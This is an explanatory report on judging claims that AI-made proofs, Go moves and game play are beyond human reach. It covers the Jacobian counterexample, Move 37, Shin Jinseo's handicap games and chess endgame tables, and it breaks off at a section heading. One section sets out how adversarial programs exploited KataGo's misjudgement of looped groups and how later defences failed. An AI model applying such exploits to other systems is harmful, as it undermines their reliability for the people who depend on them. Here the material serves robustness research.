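# Verifying claims that an AI-made game, proof, strategy or design is beyond human reach

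## What the claim means and what could count as evidence

AI systems have produced board game moves, whole games, mathematical proofs, algorithms and engineering designs that observers have said no human could have made. This report calls the finished thing being judged the artifact, to distinguish it from the system that made it. An artifact is beyond human reach if specified people, with specified tools, time and prior knowledge, could not have produced anything as good. A weaker claim is that the artifact is human-competitive, meaning at least as good as respected human work, which can be checked against work that already exists. The stronger claim depends on what people would have produced if they had tried, or tried for longer, and nobody has tested this for most artifacts.

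### One polynomial map and four claims about it

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a short formula on social media that refuted the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, one of the company's language models. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Each such map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity that measures how the map stretches space around each point. Where it is not zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart. Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether another polynomial map can always undo a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to the three numbers

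(1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)

y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains how to check the counterexample. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

People described this object in very different ways. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, wrote of AI "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recalled a forum comment from 2017, whose writer thought that "some smart undergraduate" might simply write down a counterexample. The Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves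 a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thought it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". At least four claims are in play, each stronger than the one before:

1. No human had produced the map before July 2026.
2. People of a stated skill, such as professional algebraic geometers, would have been unlikely to produce it.
3. The best people, with stated tools and time, could not have produced it.
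4. No human could produce it even in principle.

A search of the literature can support the first claim, which looks safe for this map because someone would almost certainly have noticed a counterexample to such a famous conjecture. The fourth claim is almost empty, because a language model is a program that runs as a long series of elementary steps. A person with unlimited time and paper can carry out those steps by hand, rolling dice wherever the program makes a random choice, and get the same kind of output.

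For a short artifact, the person does not even need the program. Without spaces, Alpöge's formula is 69 characters long and can be written with an alphabet of nineteen characters (ten digits, three letters and six signs). There are about 10⁸⁸ such strings. A clerk who wrote out and tested every one would eventually find the formula, but at one string a second, the clerk would test only a negligible fraction of them in the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The fact that a clerk could find the formula in principle therefore doesn't show whether a mathematician could find it in practice.

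A claim that something is beyond human reach gets its content from the limits it sets on people's expertise, tools, time and prior knowledge. Tao (2026) makes the same point about machines in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He reduces the usual prediction to a template in which some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks with some success rate, and he treats every "some" as a blank to fill in. Claims about humans have similar blanks. Once they are filled in, evidence could count against the claim, as with "A specialist in polynomial maps, with computer algebra software and one year, who does not know whether the conjecture is true, could not have found this map." This claim would be much harder to defend if the specialist knew that a counterexample exists in three variables.

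### Making, checking and understanding

Whether humans can check or understand an artifact is a separate question from whether they could have made it. Checking the Jacobian map took hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that by the time he woke the next morning, someone had already checked it in Lean, a computer language for proofs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it independently in Isabelle, a similar system, in their 20 July entry *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

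Understanding the answer took a few more days. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained at first that one could check the answer but not "tell a story" about it. Tao soon explained most of it on his blog, What's new. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three starting points lead to the same product. Alpöge's map is this multiplication restricted to a well-chosen three-dimensional slice. Tao verified by calculation that the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but he still had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

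So within days people could check, and largely explain, an object that no person had made. People also make things that other people cannot follow, such as some undocumented computer programs. Tao reports dozens of AI-generated proofs submitted to a public database of mathematical problems, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians obtained with AI in November 2026 has passed a computer check, but nobody has read it through. The shortage of readers in these cases is not evidence of whether humans could have found the arguments.

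"Obscure" and "unusual" are often used in place of "beyond reach", but they mean different things. An obscure artifact is correct, but few people know of it or ever looked for it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI has solved, and that straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. An unusual artifact is one that people could make but rarely would. Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, surprised professionals, though any beginner could have put the stone there. A claim that something is beyond reach has to specify who is trying, with what tools and for how long. For example, no team with only pen and paper could compile, in a lifetime, a seven-piece endgame table, which records perfect play for every chess position with seven or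 fewer pieces.

### The tests

Seven questions help to tell these apart.

1. Is the artifact correct, or good?
2. Does prior art exist?
3. How likely were humans to produce it?
4. How hard had humans tried?
5. Can humans match it when asked?
6. How many failed attempts, and how much computing, lie behind it?
7. What did human helpers contribute?

Correctness is easiest to settle where a problem has a generator–verifier gap, meaning that its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian map is a clear example. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems are not like this, because they call for a proof of a general statement and so offer no object to test. For those problems, the firmest check is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. The checker in their benchmark accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the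 statement they set, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. People still have to judge whether the Lean statement captures the original question. If it does, an accepted proof shows that the result is correct, but not who else could have found it. Games and designs have no equivalent check, so people judge them against a human baseline, the human performance chosen for comparison. If that baseline is weak enough, almost any game or design will look superhuman.

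Prior art is earlier human work that already contains the artifact or most of it. Contamination means that the AI's training data contained the answer or much of it. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A solution in an undigitised thesis is prior art that no model has been trained on. Another AI system's solution, if it got into the training data, is contamination without any human prior art. Contamination also comes in degrees. At one end of the range that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other end, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

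The disproof of the unit distance conjecture falls well towards that second end, because the result was new but drew heavily on earlier ideas. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n itself. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, found that the argument depends on ideas traceable, at least in retrospect, to three earlier groups of mathematicians. Humans had also already thought of using number fields, which are enlarged versions of the ordinary fractions. A mathematician interviewed by Gizmodo said the new step was letting the degree of those fields, a measure of their complexity, grow without limit.

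Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, lists four conditions for a human to have put the parts together. A good mathematician had to be spending significant time on the conjecture, be seriously trying to disprove it, believe that Erdős's original construction was worth generalising to other number fields, and know enough class field theory (a specialised part of number theory) to see that existing theorems would complete the argument. If, purely for illustration, each condition held independently for one in ten of the relevant people, one in ten thousand would have met all four. A human discovery would then have been very improbable, which is the second claim in the list above. This doesn't support the third claim, because none of the four conditions is beyond a human being.

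The last two tests concern how many attempts the machine made and how much people helped it. A system can produce the same artifact on its first try or its thousandth, and outsiders seldom learn which because of reporting bias (people announce successes and keep quiet about failures). Human help is just as easy to overlook. Alon and colleagues state that OpenAI's model generated the mathematics of the unit distance proof in one go, and that people then used an AI tool to improve the exposition. Less was public about the Jacobian map. Mathew had asked the question, but when Monash Lens covered the result, nobody outside knew how Alpöge had prompted the model or what its output looked like. If a prompt contained the decisive idea, the artifact is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together.

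### What a record of failure is worth

In judging whether a result is beyond human reach, the number of serious attempts at the problem matters more than how long it stood open, though people often cite the time. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success. The chance that n attempts all fail is then 0.98ⁿ. For five attempts that is about 0.90, so five failures would be unsurprising. For two hundred it is about 0.018, so two hundred failures would be good reason to think the problem is harder than the 2% figure implies.

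The same calculation can be run backwards, from the number of failures to the highest plausible success rate. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success, five straight failures would still happen about one time in twenty. After two hundred straight failures, any rate above roughly 1.5% is hard to believe. The years a question has gone unsolved are therefore evidence only if many people tried to solve it, and a question can easily sit in an old journal for eighty years with almost no readers.

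The weak point is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Suppose two hundred mathematicians have worked on a conjecture that is in fact false, and 195 of them tried to prove it. Those 195 could not have succeeded, however talented they were, so their failures are no evidence of how hard a counterexample is to find. Only the other five count, which brings the probability that everyone fails back up to 0.90. Usually nobody knows how many people tried each approach. If there is an even chance that the whole field shared the wrong assumption, the probability of two hundred failures is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.018, or about 0.51, and it never drops below one half however many more people fail.

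Something similar happened with the unit distance problem. Noga Alon believes it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, which suggests a very large number of attempts. But Bloom thinks it likely that most of the effort went into proving Erdős's conjecture, and Timothy Gowers, who had given the problem a little thought, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

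The Jacobian conjecture is a less clear case. Monash Lens mentions claimed proofs by two famous mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both with subtle errors, and computations confirming the two-variable case up to degree 100. None of that work could have found a counterexample in three variables. But Harvard Mathematics Department's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book according to which people suspected that the conjecture was false in higher dimensions, and some of them presumably looked for a counterexample. There seems to be no record of how many did, or for how long, and without one the 87 years since Keller's question are weak evidence for the third claim.

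### Bounds from failure and from success

If capable people spent a certain amount of effort in a suitable direction and got nowhere, the task probably required more, so past failure gives a lower bound on the human effort needed. A later human success gives an upper bound, since the task required no more effort than the successful person spent. For the Jacobian map, Arno van den Essen's work can provide both bounds. He had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985. He received Alpöge's map by email on 20 July, and by 12 September he had a derivation that uses little more than partial derivatives and school algebra (van den Essen 2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

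He began with x + x²y + x³z as one component of the map. This factors as x(1 + xy + x²z), and no component of an invertible map can factor, so any map with this component and a constant non-zero determinant would be a counterexample. He assumed that the other two components were linear in z, expanded the determinant in powers of z, and set the coefficients of z² and z to zero, taking the simplest option wherever he had a choice. The remaining equations determined the six numbers that were still unknown. The result is Alpöge's map with the coordinates rescaled.

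People can do a search with six unknowns, which weakens one argument for the map's remoteness. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map, because the determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have 1,329 non-constant coefficients that must all be zero, while the map's three components have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each). That seems right, but it applies to a search over all the coefficients, which is a much larger task than a search with six unknowns.

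However, they have to know where to search, and van den Essen had already seen Alpöge's counterexample. He started from an observation by a former student, Stefan Maubach, that the third component of Alpöge's map factors. Even then, van den Essen first thought that extending the simpler polynomial x + x²y to a three-variable example was too much to hope for. Someone who had not seen a counterexample might well have thought the same and stopped.

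Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert without a hint of k bits can always try all 2ᵏ possible hints. If each takes time t to follow up, the search takes at most about 2ᵏ × t. With a ten-bit hint and a month for each trial, that comes to 1,024 months, or about 85 years. The figures are invented, but they show how hindsight can turn a problem that would take a specialist longer than a career into one that takes weeks.

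Just knowing that a result is possible is also a hint. After the unit distance disproof, Will Sawin used the same approach to find a better construction, and he, Bloom and others applied similar techniques to another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom explained, according to Smithsonian Magazine, that people try a bit harder once they know something might be possible.

A later success also has to be human to put an upper bound on human effort. Gao (2026) extended the construction to every higher dimension in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, and discloses that the main idea was his and that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. Van den Essen had help from a colleague with Maxima, a conventional algebra program. Most people would allow that, but a claim about unaided humans would have to exclude it. A success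 by an expert who had never seen the map and worked without AI would give a much better bound than either. Such an expert may be hard to find, because Alpöge's post had more than 20 million views within two days.

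## Go: AlphaGo's Move 37 and the matches that followed

Claims about human reach are easier to test in the board game Go than for the Jacobian map. Almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and people can play against a program as often as they like. The best-known claim of this kind is about a single Go move, played by the program AlphaGo in 2016.

### The move and the first reactions

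Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points called komi, usually about 7.5. Players describe a stone's position by its line, counted from the nearest edge. Generally, stones on the third line secure territory along the side, and stones further from the edge gain influence over the centre.

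In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. AlphaGo had Black in the second game, and its Move 37 (counting both players' moves) was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Professionals often played it against stones on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line, as here, it lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the side, which most players had learned was too much to give away.

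Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then removed it, assuming that someone had passed on the wrong point. Lee thought for about 15 minutes before answering. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, told Wired that it was "not a human move". AlphaGo went on to win. In an anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive because the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it a hundred or so moves later.

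### Where "one in ten thousand" comes from

People often say that the chance of a human playing Move 37 was one in ten thousand. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, looked this figure up in the program's calculations and gave it to Cade Metz, a reporter for Wired. The figure is the output of a policy network, a neural network that assigns each legal move a probability of being played. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training the network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. They adjusted it until it gave high probabilities to the moves the players had chosen. On positions kept out of the training, the network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time. The paper covers the AlphaGo of autumn 2015. The version that played Lee had larger networks but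 worked in much the same way.

The players in those games were ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS. Most were strong amateurs, and some were professionals. The figure therefore estimates how often such players would choose the move online, not how often Lee or his rivals would choose it in a serious match.

AlphaGo could still play a move with such a low rating because the policy network mainly guided where the search looked first. At each step, the search picked the move with the highest total of its average result so far plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is how often the search has already tried it. If all moves look equally good, this rule tries each of them roughly in proportion to P, so a move rated at one in ten thousand gets its first trial after something like ten thousand trials of other moves. After that, its results can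 outweigh the low rating. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's high value by playing against itself, since the parts of the program that imitated people rated it so low. Bailey also points out that chance affected both the training and the search, so the same program might easily have played something else.

People could regularly play moves as unlikely as Move 37, even though each such move has a low probability. Before Move 37 there were 36 stones on the board and 325 empty points, so the moves that the network rated at 1 in 10,000 or less had a combined probability of at most 325/10,000, or 3.25%. A player who chose moves with the network's probabilities could therefore play one at least as unlikely as Move 37 as often as once every 31 turns, or about three times in a game with 100 turns per side.

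That is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. Move 37 alone contributes 0.01%, so the rate in that position is between once in 31 turns and once in 10,000. Narrowing the range would require the ratings of the other 324 points.

Lee played a move of this kind himself three days later. After losing the first three games, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's near the centre with Move 78 of the fourth. Metz reported that AlphaGo's estimate for this move was also about one in ten thousand. The program answered badly and lost. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported the game as Lee's first win of the match. So a human without a computer had found a one-in-ten-thousand move when it mattered. The figure shows how unusual a move is among a certain group of players, but it is very weak evidence of what the best of them can find.

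### How good Move 37 was

David Wu develops KataGo, an open-source program considerably stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. He is a strong amateur player and has spent years studying how programs analyse games. According to Wu, a recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes over that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about equally good.

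This 25% and the original 0.01% measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the move has become ordinary. AlphaGo's network predicted what people would play. KataGo learns from games against itself, and its network predicts which moves its own search will favor. The 25% therefore shows that a strong program can identify the move as a candidate without deep search, but not whether a professional would consider it.

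Wu's analysis is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim that the move decided the game. The stone may well have been useful a hundred moves later, as Hassabis writes, but a move is decisive only if the alternatives would have led to a worse result. Wu's evidence is stronger on this point because he compared the move with the alternatives.

The claim that Move 37 was beyond human reach is weaker if several other moves were about as good, because a professional could have played equally well by choosing one of them, without thinking of a shoulder hit.

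There is a reasonable reply, much of it also from Wu. Move 37 involved no difficult tactics. The likely continuations were short, and any professional could picture the shapes they would leave on the board. Professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that those shapes would be worth having over the next 50 or 100 moves, so they dismissed the move without needing to calculate. A player who chose a conventional move of equal value would have done just as well on that turn but would still have misjudged the shoulder hit, and such misjudgements add up over a whole game.

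This seems right, but it is an argument about AlphaGo's judgement in general, and one move is poor evidence for that. A random move would also have astonished the commentators. Wu himself sees a continuum. Top professionals sometimes find moves that most strong amateurs would never consider, and the programs are further along the same line. Only many moves, or many games, can show how much further along they are.

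### What professionals learned from the programs

If professionals lacked an intuition rather than an inhuman power of calculation, they might acquire it by practising with the programs. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the move it preferred. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. The comparison took 58 billion simulated continuations, about 10,000 per move.

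The study found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and such moves tended to be better ones after the programs arrived. So players did more than swap one set of standard openings for another.

The study compares periods and has no control group of professionals who never used AI, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement. It also used KataGo to rate the moves, so a player who copied the openings of similar programs would score well without understanding them. This second problem matters less for the question of human reach, because if a professional can learn to play a type of move, people can play it, wherever they got the idea. But memorised openings don't show that anyone has acquired the judgement to find such moves in a new position,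 and players' decisions can improve and still be much worse than the machine's.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz in a 2026 interview that he uses KataGo to test his own theories. For instance, he might think that playing two moves in a different order should be worth half a point more, and then check this against the program's estimate. If the estimate drops by three points, he tries to work out why. He thinks the main lesson from AI about openings was flexibility. Players used to follow long standard corner sequences, called joseki, to the end. The programs showed that either side can break off at any moment if another part of the board matters more.

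Lee Sedol was less happy with this way of learning. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports a 2024 interview in which he compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. Some players do question the AI's recommendations. Morse recalls that South Korea's Shin Jinseo, who now leads the world rankings, has pointed out KataGo recommendations in his commentaries that he believes are errors.

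The human baseline therefore depends on the date. A professional who plays a fifth-line shoulder hit today doesn't show what professionals could do in 2015, and nobody can repeat the test with Move 37 because every professional has seen it. A fairer test would use new positions where professionals in 2015 would hardly ever have chosen the best move. Wu released a network in 2024 that predicts human moves for a given rank and year, which would make such positions easier to find.

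### The matches of 2016 and 2017

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. These results impressed people more than any single move, but the matches were short, especially the second. A player with a 63% chance of winning each game would still lose all three games about one time in twenty, so the score alone could not rule out that Ke Jie was the better player.

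Informal online games around the beginning of 2017 were much stronger evidence. A version of AlphaGo called Master won 60 games against professionals without a loss. With a 5% chance of winning each game, the professionals would have lost all 60 only about one time in twenty. Their real chance was therefore probably below 5%, at least in fast games.

After that, people could learn little even from games. A player who always loses learns that the gap is large, but not whether it is as large as the gap between a champion and a good professional or between a champion and a child.

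### Measuring the gap in stones

Go players have long dealt with differences in strength by giving the weaker player a head start. In a game with a two-stone handicap, the weaker player takes Black and puts two stones on the board before White's first move, and White receives only half a point of komi. The players can raise or lower the handicap until each side wins half the games, and its size then measures the difference in strength. If Black wins only one game in ten with two stones, for example, Black needs a larger handicap.

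Morse values two stones at about 18 points and estimates that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual online games when it gives professionals that handicap. This suggests that most professionals needed more than two stones against the best programs, though each side had only a minute per move in those games.

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers meant the stones and his extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points and became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, as 천 reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). He won the third by 11.5 points.

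The settings held KataGo back. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. Morse adds, apparently at second hand, that the organisers had turned down KataGo's handicap mode. Wu built this mode by training the program in games where one side could simulate more continuations than the other and learned which risky moves work against an opponent who can't see as far ahead. Without the mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so it sets fewer traps when it is behind. Morse says the sponsors may switch on both the handicap mode and thinking on the opponent's time for a rematch next year, again with two stones.

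Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. Shin's two wins are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true chance of winning each game anywhere from about 9% to 99%. They still suggest that he did better against FineArt than other professionals do. If his chance had been 10% in each game, he would have won at least two of the three only about 3% of the time. His own strength, his five hours, the settings or all of these together could explain the difference.

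The margins are more informative than the wins. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points. He won by 11.5, so he lost 7 points to KataGo during the game, compared with about 14 in the second. Black's advantage from moving first in a game without komi is also around 7 points. Morse notes that the third game, taken literally, therefore implies that Shin could have kept such a game close, but he doesn't believe it, with good reason. Shin gave up some of those points on purpose to simplify the position, as a player with a large lead can. With a smaller lead he would have had to play differently, and KataGo would have had more chances to gain from complicated fights.

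Shin's preparation also makes it harder to say whose skill the match measured. In the second game he chose the "flying knife", a very long joseki that fills much of one corner and leaves less of the board in which to lose points. Morse says Shin had memorised the correct answers from KataGo's own analysis. Shin therefore won after years of studying with AI, though without its help during play. Finding out what people could have achieved without AI would require a player who had never trained with it, and there may be none left near the top.

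Morse and Wu both place the machine's advantage in judgement, as with Move 37, although most people would have expected a computer to be stronger at calculation. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading, or working out sequences of moves, in all three games, but worse at judging which of several good outcomes was best. Wu says professionals occasionally calculate better than the top programs in sharp fights, but he has never heard of one outplaying a program through better judgement over the course of a game.

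It is less certain how far KataGo itself falls short of perfect play. Morse would be surprised if a perfect player could beat it by more than about 14 points, roughly the value of one full stone. Nobody can check this, because full-board Go has no equivalent of a chess endgame table. On certain endgame puzzles, however, an exact solver can play perfectly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) found that KataGo had a success rate of 90.8% in matches against such a solver, so it makes mistakes even where perfect play can be computed.

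### Programs that beat KataGo without playing good Go

A handicap measures strength against someone who is trying to play well in the normal way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained a program solely to beat KataGo, letting it practise against a fixed copy. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without a handicap. Yet it was a weak Go player, and according to *Champion Model Is No Go*, even a middling human could have countered its moves.

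The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one of these wins. The attacking program stays close to the edge and lets KataGo build up the centre. At move 74 it starts to surround one of KataGo's groups, using stones that look dead. The group grows until it joins up with itself in a loop, and the attacker closes in on it from outside over the next hundred or more moves. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging whether a looped group is safe. Such groups rarely occur in normal games, so a program that learns from its own games gets little practice with them.

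People could use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games on KGS against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. He needed no handicap, but he relied on a trick that another program had found. Given Pelrine's wins, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* goes too far when it describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Shin was the first to do so in an official match, and he did it by playing good Go.

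So the claim that no human can beat KataGo in an even game depends on what the human knows. A champion who plays normally probably can't beat it, but in 2023 an amateur who knew about the loops could. KataGo's average strength reflects the positions that come up when both players want to play well, so it did not reveal a weakness in positions that neither player would normally create.

Wu's project responded by training KataGo on the positions it had misjudged. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the problem, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the loop.

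KataGo has continued training since then. Morse says that the familiar version of the trick no longer works, and that it played no part in Shin's wins. He still believes that KataGo misjudges many other kinds of position. He thinks the loop became famous because people found it easy to understand, and he sees no reason why the remaining weaknesses should be as simple.

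## Chess: endgame tables and the detection of computer help

Nobody can say how far KataGo is from perfect play on a full Go board. In chess, computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. For positions with more pieces, a tested model estimates how often players of each strength make mistakes.

### Perfect play, worked out backwards

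A program builds an endgame table backwards from checkmate, where a player's king is under attack and has no escape. For a given set of pieces, it lists every possible arrangement, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It then fills in the results:

1. It marks a position as lost if the player to move is already checkmated.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
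3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, moving further from checkmate each time, until it finds nothing new. All the remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to be built first. A separate check then confirms that every entry agrees with the entries for positions one move away.

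A king and queen against a lone king have about 37,200 possible positions after symmetry is taken into account. Each further piece multiplies the number by roughly 60, and the seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions. Each step is simple, but a person who settled one position every second would need 13 million years to compile the seven-piece tables.

Some wins in the tables contradict what experts believed. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops, but the tables show that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves. The longest forced win with seven or fewer pieces, found in 2012, takes 549 moves. Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables, but in 2021 Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position where the winning side needs 584 moves just to reach checkmate or a winning capture or promotion.

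Playing out such a win is hard even if each move is within a person's ability. Suppose a player has a 99% chance of keeping the win on each move and can't regain it after a mistake. The chance of getting through 549 moves is 0.99⁵⁴⁹, or about one in 250.

### Walter Browne against a perfect defence

The best-known match between a human and an endgame table involved a much shorter win, with king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen wins from nearly every position, and with perfect play it captures the rook or gives checkmate within 31 moves. The columnist Rubery explains in *MARK RUBERY CHESS* that the ending can seem fairly easy in tournaments because defenders usually don't know how to make it difficult.

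In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win this ending against Belle, a Bell telephone company program that had the table for it and could therefore defend perfectly. He had to succeed within 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the chess blogger DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, Browne conceded a draw in the first game after 45 moves. He prepared better for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. In the final 16 moves he repeatedly put Belle in zugzwang, a situation where a player would be fine if they could pass but every legal move makes things worse.

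The rematch refuted the claim, reasonable after the first game, that no grandmaster could win this ending in time against perfect defence. A narrower claim, that a grandmaster needs special preparation to do it, fits both games, although two games by one player are thin evidence. Browne seems much more likely to have learned how the defence works than to have become a much stronger player, so the first game showed only that he could not win without that knowledge.

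The result also depended on the move limit. Perfect play takes at most 31 moves, and Browne needed all 50. With a limit of 40, he would have failed in both games, and people might have come to believe that only computers could win this ending. His method was good enough for tournament chess but still far from matching the table.

The longest wins may be harder to learn. People can study queen against rook because a few patterns recur. The grandmaster John Nunn, who has written three books based on endgame tables, describes one of them, a "third-rank defence". The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins that Lewis Stiller computed around 1991 and thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than a beginner would. That is one writer's impression. There seems to be no trial like Browne's for these endings, and someone may find a pattern in them.

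### How to detect a computer from the moves

Most positions have too many pieces for a table, but chess programs, called engines, now play far better than any human. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth therefore use them as a "relatively omniscient" guide to how good a move is. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has developed this approach into a method for detecting players who secretly get help from an engine. It needs only the moves and the player's Elo rating, a number based on past results that is around 2800 for the world's best players.

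Regan's model gives every legal move a probability, like the policy network behind the one-in-ten-thousand figure for Move 37. The engine first evaluates each move. If p₁ is the probability of the engine's first choice, the formula in Regan's talk *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* gives any other move i the probability

pᵢ = p₁ raised to the power mᵢ, where mᵢ = exp((δᵢ/s)ᶜ)

Here δᵢ is how much worse the engine rates move i than its first choice. The parameter s is sensitivity, and players with a low s notice small differences between moves. The parameter c is consistency, and players with a high c make fewer large mistakes. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₁. For instance, if a position has four legal moves and m is 2, 3 and 3 for the three weaker ones, the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

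Regan (2022) explains in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* that he fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players with similar ratings. He then ran millions of random trials with artificial players to confirm that honest play gives a bell curve at every rating level. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), an article for tournament officials, reports that players rated 1400 typically choose the engine's top move about 39% of the time, players near 2100 about 50%, and players rated 2800 about 61%.

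Suppose a player's rating implies that 55% of their moves will match the engine's, but 70% match over 250 moves (about ten games). That is 175 matches, compared with an expected 137.5. If the moves are independent, the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7.9 matches, so the excess of 37.5 matches is about 4.8 standard deviations (a z-score of 4.8). An honest player would do this well by chance about once in a million times.

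The full test also accounts for how hard each position was. If a player has only one sensible way to recapture a piece, almost everyone would choose the engine's move, so the match is hardly evidence of computer help. Regan's quicker screening test uses broad averages instead, and players who score high on it have often faced unusually clear-cut positions. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score equivalent to five standard deviations but won only 4 points out of 9.

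### Why one in a million is not enough

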